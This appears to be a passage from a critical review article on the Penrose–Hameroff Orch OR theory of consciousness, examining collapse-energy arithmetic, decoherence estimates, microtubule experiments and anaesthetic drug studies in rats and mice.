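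Gm²/a ≈ (6.7 × 10⁻¹¹)(2.0 × 10⁻²⁶)² / (2.5 × 10⁻¹⁵) ≈ 10⁻⁴⁷ J.

For a collapse after 25 milliseconds, one cycle of a 40 Hz wave, the total has to be

E_G ≈ ħ/τ ≈ (1.05 × 10⁻³⁴) / 0.025 ≈ 4 × 10⁻³³ J.

Dividing the second figure by the first gives about 4 × 10¹⁴ nuclei. A tubulin weighs about as much as 9,000 carbon atoms, so this is about 4 × 10¹⁰ tubulins. Hameroff and Penrose give 2 × 10¹⁰, which is close enough for such a rough estimate.

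Hameroff and Penrose suppose that 0.1% of the roughly 10⁹ tubulins in a neuron take part, so a conscious moment would need 20,000 neurons. This falls within the range of 10,000 to 100,000 that several neuroscientists have proposed for the groups of neurons behind a thought or perception. But nobody has measured the 0.1%. They defend it by analogy with superconductors, in which only a small fraction of the components are in the shared quantum state. A share of 1% would give 2,000 neurons and 0.01% would give 200,000, both outside that range, so the agreement with neuroscience is not evidence for the theory.

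The 2014 review also misstates E_G for this same case. Responding to Tuszynski, Hameroff and Penrose put it at about 10⁻¹⁰ electronvolts, thousands of times more than the 2.6 × 10⁻¹⁴ electronvolts their formula gives. Neither the tubulin count nor their answer to Tuszynski depends on the wrong figure.

The proposal depends more seriously on the assumption that mass is concentrated in nuclei. The Gran Sasso experiment excluded this assumption for Diósi's version of collapse, and without it the brain doesn't have enough tubulin for such tiny displacements.

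### Beat frequencies

Twenty-five milliseconds is a very long time for a warm protein to stay in superposition. This figure also fits brain waves less well than it seems to, because τ is only an average. Collapses would come at irregular intervals, and Hameroff and Penrose admit that it is hard to see how these could produce a steady 40 Hz rhythm.

Their alternative uses beats, the slow throbbing that people hear when two notes are almost in tune. Adding two vibrations of frequencies f₁ and f₂ gives

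cos(2πf₁t) + cos(2πf₂t) = 2 cos[π(f₁ + f₂)t] cos[π(f₁ − f₂)t].

The first factor on the right is a fast vibration at the average frequency, and the second makes its strength rise and fall slowly. Quantum probabilities depend on the square of the amplitude, so they rise and fall f₁ − f₂ times a second. Two states at 10.000000 and 10.000040 megahertz would therefore beat at 40 Hz. Hameroff and Penrose extend the collapse rule to this case, so that collapse turns the superposition into an ordinary oscillation at the beat frequency and fixes where that oscillation is in its cycle, rather than choosing one of two positions. Sergi and colleagues say the small difference in frequency might come from the mixed directions of dendritic microtubules, though they call the idea speculative.

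With beats, the superposition no longer has to last the whole 25 milliseconds. The 2014 review suggests about 10⁻⁸ seconds is enough. Hameroff put the requirement at 10⁻⁷ seconds in a comment under *On the quantum theory of consciousness*, a critical 2015 article on Mapping Ignorance.

A faster collapse needs a larger E_G, and so more tubulin. For τ = 10⁻⁸ seconds, Hameroff and Penrose estimate that about 10⁹ neurons, or 1% of the brain, would have to take part. Their own 25-millisecond calculation implies about half the brain. A collapse in 10⁻⁸ seconds is 2.5 million times faster, so it needs 2.5 million times as many tubulins, or 5 × 10¹⁶. If 0.1% of each neuron's tubulins take part, as before, that means 5 × 10¹⁰ neurons. Elsewhere they pair the 10⁹ neurons with 10¹⁸ tubulins, which would be every tubulin in those cells.

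A collapse time τ of 10⁻⁸ seconds also fails to meet Penrose and Hameroff's own requirement that τ be much longer than one cycle of the fast vibration. At 10 megahertz, a cycle takes 10⁻⁷ seconds, ten times longer than τ. If τ is instead 10⁻⁶ seconds, or ten cycles, the same scaling gives 5 × 10⁸ neurons, a more reasonable number, but the superposition would have to last a hundred times longer.

I think the energies pose a deeper problem. At τ = 10⁻⁸ seconds, the energy uncertainty E_G is about 400,000 times larger than the energy difference meant to produce the 40 Hz beat. Hameroff and Penrose treat the two energies as exact, so they assume the steady rhythm in their extended rule rather than explain it. It is also unclear what happens to Penrose's non-computable choice between tubulin states if collapse now only fixes the timing of an oscillation.

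### Objections to the qubit

The move away from changes of shape was a response to criticism. In *Penrose-Hameroff orchestrated objective-reduction proposal for human consciousness is not biologically feasible* (2009), the chemist Laura McKemmish and colleagues found that tubulin changes shape through an irreversible chemical reaction, whereas the proposed qubit required a vibration that could swing back and forth. The reaction splits GTP, a molecule that supplies cells with energy. If each of a neuron's 10⁹ tubulins switched ten million times a second, as Hameroff had in mind, and used one GTP molecule each time, some 25,000 neurons would consume the brain's entire 20 watts.

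Hameroff and Penrose accepted the objection about energy and heat. They called their early descriptions of shape-switching "admittedly, though unintentionally, misleading" and said that dipoles are enough. McKemmish and colleagues had also objected that the electrons in a single benzene ring spread evenly around it and so cannot switch between two states. Hameroff and Penrose agreed, but replied that they had always required at least two neighbouring rings.

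Another objection concerned Fröhlich condensation, which Orch OR had relied on to keep the tubulins coherent. In 1968 the physicist Herbert Fröhlich proposed that if energy flows fast enough into vibrating molecules, it will gather in their lowest-frequency vibration, making them move together. This would resemble a Bose–Einstein condensate, in which many particles share one quantum state. Jeffrey Reimers, McKemmish and colleagues studied Fröhlich's equations in 2009 and concluded that such a condensate would be extremely incoherent. Even its strong classical effects would require parts of the system to be hotter than 500 kelvin, about 230 °C.

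Hameroff and Penrose replied that this work had modelled a microtubule as a single line of tubulins, whereas an earlier simulation of a two-dimensional sheet had produced vibration patterns that matched the places where other proteins attach. They also appealed to newer laboratory measurements of resonance. Their criticism of the single-line model is fair, but strong vibrations can be entirely classical, so the simulated patterns don't show that microtubules have the coherence the theory needs. The 2014 review still proposes a mechanism like Fröhlich's.

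The journal printed the review with several commentaries. In one, *The revised Penrose–Hameroff orchestrated objective-reduction proposal … is not scientifically justified*, Reimers, McKemmish and colleagues (2013) argued that the revision had made the proposal worse, because the old qubit could at least be tested. The electric dipoles in the new version come from London forces, weak attractions that arise when a momentary shift of electrons in one molecule induces a shift in its neighbour. These shifts are fluctuations, but a qubit needs two definite states. Reimers and colleagues asked for an exact description of the states, how they become entangled and how they stay coherent for long enough.

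Hameroff and Penrose answered seven other commentaries in *Reply to seven commentaries on "Consciousness in the universe"* (2014) and responded to this one separately, at greater length, in *Reply to criticism of the 'Orch OR qubit'* (2014). According to Mapping Ignorance, they described the single-tubulin qubit as a schematic cartoon and said that the real qubit was the helical path, which had been part of the theory since 2002. Hameroff had called such qubits "topological dipole qubits" in *Quantum mathematical cognition requires quantum brain biology*. Topological quantum computing stores information in an overall pattern that small local disturbances cannot easily change, which would be very useful in a warm cell. But a path does not gain this protection just by winding around a tube. The reply clarified which object is meant to be the qubit but did not give the exact states the critics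 wanted.

Hameroff and Penrose now favour magnetic dipoles, which avoid the objection about London forces because an electron's spin has two definite states. However, E_G depends on moving mass, and they concede that the effect of spin on the position of nuclei is "less clear". Their tubulin calculation uses the displacement expected from electric dipoles. Unless flipping a spin moves nuclei by a similar distance, spin qubits would lack the gravitational energy that is supposed to make them collapse.

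### Objections from biology

Each tubulin has an alpha half and a beta half. In the A-lattice, alpha halves sit beside beta halves in the next column, all the way around the tube. In the B-lattice, alpha sits beside alpha and beta beside beta, except along a seam. Penrose and Hameroff prefer the A-lattice because its helical paths are unbroken, and in 1998 Hameroff predicted that dendrites in the cortex would contain mostly A-lattice microtubules. Studies of mouse brains have found mostly the B-lattice.

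Hameroff and Penrose reply that these microtubules have several seams, so that about a third of their structure is of the A type. They add that microtubules may switch between the two types, that the theory might need the A-lattice only briefly and in a few places, and that the B-lattice might also work, though less well. These replies don't formally withdraw the prediction, but they leave little that a study of brain tissue could contradict. A few extra seams also don't provide what the theory required, because a path winding right around the tube would still cross mostly B-type contacts.

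If suitable microtubules are rare, it is harder to find enough tubulins. Danko Georgiev had already objected that the brain might not have enough, because so few could plausibly take part. Hameroff and Penrose answered with the figure of 2 × 10¹⁰ and said that the participating share could be small and spread over many neurons. That is arithmetically possible, but a smaller share means the quantum state has to extend across more cells, through more gap junctions.

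Grush and Churchland raised a simpler objection. Colchicine, a gout drug, stops microtubules from reassembling, yet patients who take it stay conscious. Hameroff and Penrose replied that colchicine doesn't reach the brain from the blood and that neurons don't constantly take apart and rebuild their microtubules anyway. When experimenters put the drug directly into animals' brains, it severely impaired cognition. The reply defeats the objection but doesn't support quantum computation, since neurons also need microtubules to transport supplies.

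### Copying and deliberation

In *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon*, Adlam, McQueen and Waegell (2025) accept for the sake of argument that the brain could host a large quantum state, and ask whether such a state could make decisions. They start from the premise that an agent must build a model of the world, use it to work out what each possible action would lead to, and reliably carry out the best one. Someone deciding whether to walk or take the bus has to run the same model of the morning twice, once for each option, which means copying the model.

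Quantum mechanics forbids any device that perfectly copies every unknown state. A device that correctly copies each of two states will turn a superposition of them into an entangled pair rather than two separate copies. Imperfect copying is possible, and the best method for making two copies reaches a fidelity of 5/6, where 1 is a perfect match and a random guess averages 1/2. The fidelity falls towards 2/3 as the number of copies grows. Even an agent with unlimited perfect copies would fail, because a purely quantum process without collapse cannot reliably compare the simulated outcomes and carry out the best action.

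However, the agent can copy its information perfectly if it knows in advance which set of clearly distinguishable states the information will arrive in. But it is then doing what a classical computer does, and Adlam and colleagues ask what the quantum part of Orch OR would be for. I find this step less convincing than the rest, because quantum computers also start from ordinary data that their users can copy freely, and they still benefit from superpositions during the computation.

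Orch OR can avoid the argument more directly if deliberation is classical and only consciousness is quantum. This seems close to what Hameroff and Penrose describe. In their account, quantum and classical phases alternate, and each collapse leaves tubulins in definite states that can affect firing and memory. Adlam and colleagues reply that these states are not enough, because the theory identifies the experience with the collapse itself, and different experiences could end in the same tubulin states. A collapse could then still influence what a person does, but it is unclear how the person could remember what the experience was like or take it into account.

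## Whether quantum states last in the brain, and what experiments have found

Orch OR requires tubulins to stay in superposition for about 25 milliseconds, or about 10⁻⁸ seconds in the version with beat frequencies. In a warm brain, heat and passing ions may destroy the superposition much sooner.

### Estimates of the decoherence time

The best-known estimate is very short. Tegmark (1999), in *The Importance of Quantum Decoherence in Brain Processes*, considered a "kink", a place along a microtubule where the tubulins' electric dipoles switch direction. The kink carries about a thousand elementary charges. Tegmark supposed that it was in two places at once, further apart than the 24-nanometre width of the tube. A nearby ion feels a slightly different force from each position, and so becomes entangled with the kink after a time of roughly

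t ≈ a³√(mkT) / (N g q² s).

Here a is the distance to the ion, m is its mass, kT is the thermal energy, N is the number of charges in superposition, g is Coulomb's constant, q is the charge of an electron, and s is the separation between the two positions. The result is about 10⁻¹³ seconds. Tegmark found 10⁻¹⁹ seconds or less for a neuron that is both firing and not firing, with a million sodium ions in a superposition of being inside and outside its membrane.

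Hagan, Hameroff and Tuszyński replied in 2002 with *Quantum Computation in Brain Microtubules?*. They agreed that superpositions of firing neurons are unlikely, but said that Orch OR does not use them. It doesn't use superposed kinks either. They replaced Tegmark's separation with the width of an atomic nucleus, which is about ten million times smaller. They also treated tubulin as a dipole instead of a bare charge, and accounted for water weakening electric forces. These changes lengthened the estimated decoherence time to between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁴ seconds. Later authors have misreported this figure. Ma and Wang, for example, give it as 10⁻¹⁶ seconds, which is shorter than Tegmark's estimate.

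Hagan and colleagues had to propose extra shielding to reach 25 milliseconds. They suggested that ordered water and a gel of the protein actin surround bundles of microtubules and keep stray ions about ten times further away, which would let quantum states last 10 to 100 milliseconds. The gel would then liquefy to let signals in and out. This was also their answer to another of Tegmark's objections, that any quantum system exchanging information with neurons would decohere along with them.

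The smaller separation accounts for most of the improvement, and it is hard to justify. The nuclei move by about a femtometre, which matters for gravity, but ions respond to electric charge. In the 2014 version of Orch OR, electrons shift by about a nanometre. If a single electron moves that far, Tegmark's formula gives a decoherence time of about 10⁻⁹ seconds, even using Hagan and colleagues' assumptions about the distance to the ion and the weakening of electric forces. This time also falls in proportion to the number of charges in superposition, and a conscious moment would involve at least 10¹⁰ tubulins.

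Hagan and colleagues also objected that Tegmark's formula predicts faster decoherence at lower temperatures, the opposite of what physicists observe. They were right about the formula, but correcting it wouldn't make quantum states in the brain last longer. To avoid exaggerating decoherence, Tegmark assumed that the ion's position was as sharply defined as quantum uncertainty allows. This minimum spread grows as the ion cools, which makes the predicted decoherence faster. At body temperature, a more realistic, wider spread would make decoherence faster than Tegmark calculated.

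Wiest objects that Tegmark's calculation assumes thermal equilibrium, which a living thing reaches only when it dies. Hagan and colleagues similarly compare microtubules to lasers, which work at room temperature because energy flows in faster than disorder can build up. However, a laser keeps light waves in step, which is different from keeping matter in a superposition of two arrangements.

Echternach (2026), an independent researcher sympathetic to quantum biology, gives a newer estimate in *Dimensional convergence at the nanoscale*. It uses measurements of water trapped in a flat channel about 1.5 nanometres high. The water's dielectric constant, which measures how strongly a material weakens electric forces, was about 1,030 along the channel, compared with 74 in deeper channels. If water beside tubulin behaved the same way, Tegmark's estimate of how long quantum states last would become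 (1,030/74)² ≈ 194 times longer. Nobody has shown that it does, and Echternach cites other research in which water near proteins often has a lower dielectric constant than usual.

| Estimate | Decoherence time | Enough for 25 ms? | Enough for 10⁻⁸ s? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tegmark | 10⁻¹³ s | No | No |
| Echternach | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ s | No | No |
| Hagan and colleagues, revised formula | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ s | No | Yes |
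| Hagan and colleagues, with water and gel | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ s | Over most of the range | Yes |

All of these are calculations. As Echternach points out, nobody has measured the decoherence time in an intact microtubule.

### Experiments on microtubules

Supporters of Orch OR cite a growing body of laboratory work, but it bears on three claims. The first is that anaesthetics act on microtubules, which could be true even if the brain works entirely classically. The second is that microtubules show quantum effects, which need not involve gravity or consciousness. The third is that gravitational collapse in microtubules produces experience, which only Orch OR and its close relatives claim.

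Anirban Bandyopadhyay's group measured how single microtubules conduct alternating current and reported resonances at kilohertz, megahertz, gigahertz and terahertz frequencies. The 2014 version of Orch OR used these frequencies to set its faster collapse times. The group also found that microtubules conducted less when they dried out, and reported that driving the resonances in cultured neurons changed how the cells fired. Echternach notes that the electrical results come largely from this one group and have not yet been independently replicated. Even if other laboratories confirm them, the resonances may not be quantum, since classical objects such as bells and guitar strings also resonate.

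Two other experiments concern tryptophan, an amino acid that absorbs ultraviolet light and glows. Aarat Kalra and colleagues (2023) measured how far the absorbed energy travels through a microtubule, using a dye to intercept it, as described in *Self-referential processing as the biological switch between classical and quantum functioning* (Roeloffs and Tuszynski, 2026). The energy spread about 6.6 nanometres, which is roughly the size of one tubulin and further than the standard theory of energy hopping predicts. Ma and Wang report that the anaesthetics isoflurane and etomidate significantly shortened this distance.

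Roeloffs and Tuszynski describe this as a quantum state lasting up to 5 nanoseconds, while Ma and Wang put it at about 10⁻⁸ seconds, just long enough for the beat version of Orch OR. But these figures may only measure how long the energy stayed in the microtubule. If the energy hopped from one tryptophan to the next, any superposition could have been far briefer. Echternach, who finds the result encouraging, accepts that it does not settle this question. The effect of the anaesthetics is also ambiguous, because a molecule lodged near a tryptophan can disturb energy transfer even if it causes unconsciousness in some other way.

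Nathan Babcock and colleagues (2024) looked for superradiance, in which many molecules share an excitation and emit light together, faster than they would separately. The fraction of absorbed light that was re-emitted was 12.4% for free tryptophan, 6.8% for tryptophan in separate tubulins, and 17.6% on average for assembled microtubules. The rise when tubulins assemble into microtubules suggests cooperation between tryptophans. Echternach stresses that the measured gain over free tryptophan was about 1.4 times, and that the enhancements of a thousand times or more cited in discussions of this work come from computer models of larger structures.

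In those models the effect becomes more robust as the network grows, so Roeloffs and Tuszynski suggest that large size could help the brain stay coherent. But the robustness they cite is against static disorder (fixed differences between the tryptophans), whereas decoherence comes from changing surroundings. They also argue that superradiance takes only 0.2 picoseconds and so finishes before thermal effects set in after about 10 picoseconds. Even if that is right, 10 picoseconds is a thousand times too short for the beat version.

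Babcock's team used ultraviolet light, which is a further difficulty because there is very little of it inside a skull. A photon at the wavelength they used, 280 nanometres, carries more than 160 times the typical thermal energy at body temperature. In *Quantum Information Flow in Microtubule Tryptophan Networks*, Gassab, Pusuluk and Craddock (2026) mention chemical reactions with oxygen as another possible source of the energy, but they do not assume that such excitations compute anything in neurons.

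Their simulation of the eight tryptophans in one tubulin also shows why superradiance is weak support for Orch OR. A superradiant state emits its energy as light so quickly that it loses most of its coherence within about a nanosecond. "Dark" states, which emit very little light, stayed coherent for tens of nanoseconds. That would be long enough for the beat version, but the simulation included only losses from emitted light and left out the constant jostling by water and protein. It also covered a single excitation in one tubulin, whereas the beat version requires roughly 10¹⁶ tubulins in a joint superposition.

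Photosynthesis is the usual precedent for quantum coherence in warm living things. Researchers reported long-lived quantum signals in light-harvesting proteins in 2007, and at room temperature in 2010. Echternach notes that later work attributed much of the signal to molecular vibrations, and that scientists still dispute whether electronic coherence helps photosynthesis.

### Anaesthetics and microtubule drugs

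Wiest develops Hameroff's early interest in anaesthetics, starting from two old observations. Anaesthetic gases are more potent the better they dissolve in olive oil, and half doses of two different gases together act as a full dose, even if the two affect a given ion channel very differently. Wiest infers that the gases share one main target and argues that microtubules are the best candidate, because a modelling study predicted the potency of several gases from how strongly they bind inside tubulin. Disturbance of a delicate quantum state by that binding, if it occurs, could explain why gases that attach weakly to many proteins remove consciousness so selectively.

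The argument is a good reason to test microtubules, but not to exclude other targets. GABA receptors normally quieten neurons, and mice without working ones are somewhat resistant to isoflurane. Wiest accepts that these receptors contribute. Ma and Wang add that nobody has yet shown in real microtubules that anaesthetics dampen quantum signals in proportion to their potency.

Drugs that alter microtubules offer a more direct test. Colchicine, the subject of the early dispute, does not get into the brain from the blood, but some epothilones, a family of cancer drugs that stabilise microtubules, do. Wiest's laboratory gave one of these, epothilone B, to eight male rats. Khan, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Microtubule-Stabilizer Epothilone B Delays Anesthetic-Induced Unconsciousness in Rats*, put each rat in a chamber with 4% isoflurane and recorded when it lost its righting reflex (the ability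 to get back on its feet within 30 seconds of being turned over). After an injection of epothilone B, the rats took an average of 69 seconds longer to lose the reflex. Seven of the eight took longer, and the effect size was large (Cohen's d = 1.9). The people taking the measurements did not know when the rats had received the drug.

But every session with the drug came after the sessions without it, so the rats may have built up tolerance to isoflurane. Four other rats that never received epothilone also became 69 seconds slower over a longer series of sessions. Khan and colleagues reply that the main group had shown no upward trend before the injection, and they estimate that tolerance could explain at most about 40 of the 69 seconds. However, when they left out eight outlying measurements, the 95% confidence interval for the whole difference was only 13 to 43 seconds, so tolerance could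 account for nearly all of it. A second group of rats on the same schedule, injected with everything except the epothilone, would have made the result much easier to interpret.

A later experiment on mice found the opposite effect with a closely related drug. In *Microtubule-modulating drugs alter sensitivity to isoflurane in mice* (2025), Li, You and colleagues injected 12 mice with epothilone D daily for two weeks. They then raised the isoflurane concentration in small steps to find the level at which half the animals lost the righting reflex. This was 0.75% for the treated mice and 0.97% for mice given saline, so the drug had made the treated mice more sensitive to isoflurane.

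Results for other drugs in the same study make its findings harder to interpret. Vinblastine, which breaks microtubules down, lowered the threshold as much as epothilone D, which stabilises them. Paclitaxel, another stabiliser, raised it slightly, from 0.98% to 1.05%, although little of it reaches the brain. The study is also weakened because the control mice received plain saline without the drugs' solvents, and because epothilone D changed the acidity and carbon dioxide level of the blood.

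The two epothilone experiments don't strictly contradict each other, because they differ in much more than species:

| | Khan and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Drug and dose | Epothilone B, 0.75 mg/kg | Epothilone D, 2 mg/kg |
| Injections | One, or two for two of the rats | Daily for 14 days |
| Time of testing | Repeatedly, for up to 22 days | About a day after the last injection |
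| Main measure | Time to unconsciousness at 4% isoflurane | Concentration needed for unconsciousness |

The time an animal takes to fall unconscious depends partly on how quickly it breathes in the gas, so it is not a pure measure of sensitivity. Two weeks of daily injections may change neurons in ways a single dose does not. But Li and colleagues also timed their mice at a fixed concentration of 1.2%, and the mice on epothilone D tended to lose the reflex sooner, though the difference was not statistically significant.

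Ma and Wang nevertheless write that a later study, by Li and colleagues, "broadly replicated and extended" the rat result. Only the small paclitaxel effect agrees with the prediction that stabilising microtubules should make animals harder to anaesthetise. Evidence from patients is also mixed. In a study of breast cancer surgery, women who had received taxanes, the group of stabilisers that includes paclitaxel, needed more opioid painkiller, but the amount of anaesthetic they received did not differ significantly.

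The mouse study gives some support to the claim that microtubules influence how isoflurane works, but it doesn't show that the influence is quantum. A drug that disrupts the transport of supplies to synapses could change an animal's response to anaesthetics without any quantum effect. Wiest answers that isoflurane's effects on synapses do not seem to involve microtubules. Even if that is so, weeks of treatment with another drug could still alter the synapses on which isoflurane acts.

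### How supporters and critics read the evidence

Wiest combines these findings into one argument. In this argument, the anaesthetic research suggests that microtubules are involved in consciousness, the optical experiments show that microtubules have quantum properties at room temperature, and Bandyopadhyay's recordings connect microtubules to the firing of neurons. Wiest also cites brain scans by Kerskens and López-Pérez, who used an MRI sequence designed to suppress ordinary signals. In awake people, they found a faint signal in time with the heartbeat, which they interpreted as evidence of entanglement. The signal faded with sleep and was related to short-term memory.

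Ma and Wang report that no independent group has confirmed the MRI signal. A critic has argued that blood flow and the brain's pulsing could produce it, and that small changes to the scanner settings can make it appear or vanish. The scans detect hydrogen nuclei, mostly in water, so even a confirmed result would not be evidence for microtubules in particular.

Arias-Carrión, Ortega-Robles and Manjarrez (2026) conclude in *Quantum-Inspired and Non-Classical Approaches to Consciousness* that no study has demonstrated entanglement, long-lived coherence or collapse in neural tissue by the standards physicists apply to controlled quantum systems. Ma and Wang are more encouraged by the microtubule research, but they too want larger, preregistered studies from independent laboratories.

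Tuszynski, who co-wrote the 2002 reply to Tegmark, still thinks that microtubules have important quantum states. But he and Roeloffs now write that the lack of experimental support has cast doubt on gravitational collapse, and they propose that the brain switches between quantum and classical processing through known electrical and chemical mechanisms. If they are right, Orch OR could be false even if nearly all the laboratory evidence cited for it is sound.

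### Proposed tests

Some of the proposed experiments use isotopes, atoms of the same element that have different nuclei but are almost identical chemically. A 2018 study in mice found that xenon isotopes with nuclear spin were weaker anaesthetics than those without it. Wiest finds this baffling if anaesthetics work by ordinary chemical binding, but Ma and Wang say that spin-sensitive chemical reactions, or more conventional differences, might explain it. Hartmut Neven and colleagues have outlined further xenon tests on fruit flies and on brain organoids, small pieces of brain-like tissue grown from cells. Positive results would not specifically support Penrose, because Neven's team links experience to the formation of superpositions rather than to their collapse.

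Echternach suggests repeating Babcock's measurements with isoflurane, propofol and xenon to see whether each reduces the cooperative glow at clinical doses, and whether the glow returns when the drug washes out. Mutating particular tryptophans would show whether the effect depends on the network. Ma and Wang propose comparing many anaesthetics in this way to check whether the size of the effect varies with their potency, and recording microtubule signals alongside brain waves.

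The most direct proposal is to measure the decoherence time. Echternach recommends two-dimensional electronic spectroscopy, which hits a sample with extremely short laser pulses and can show whether excitations in different molecules stay in phase. Echternach expects any coherence in purified microtubules to last from femtoseconds to picoseconds. A few picoseconds would be longer than Tegmark's estimate, but still more than a thousand times too short for even the fast version of Orch OR.
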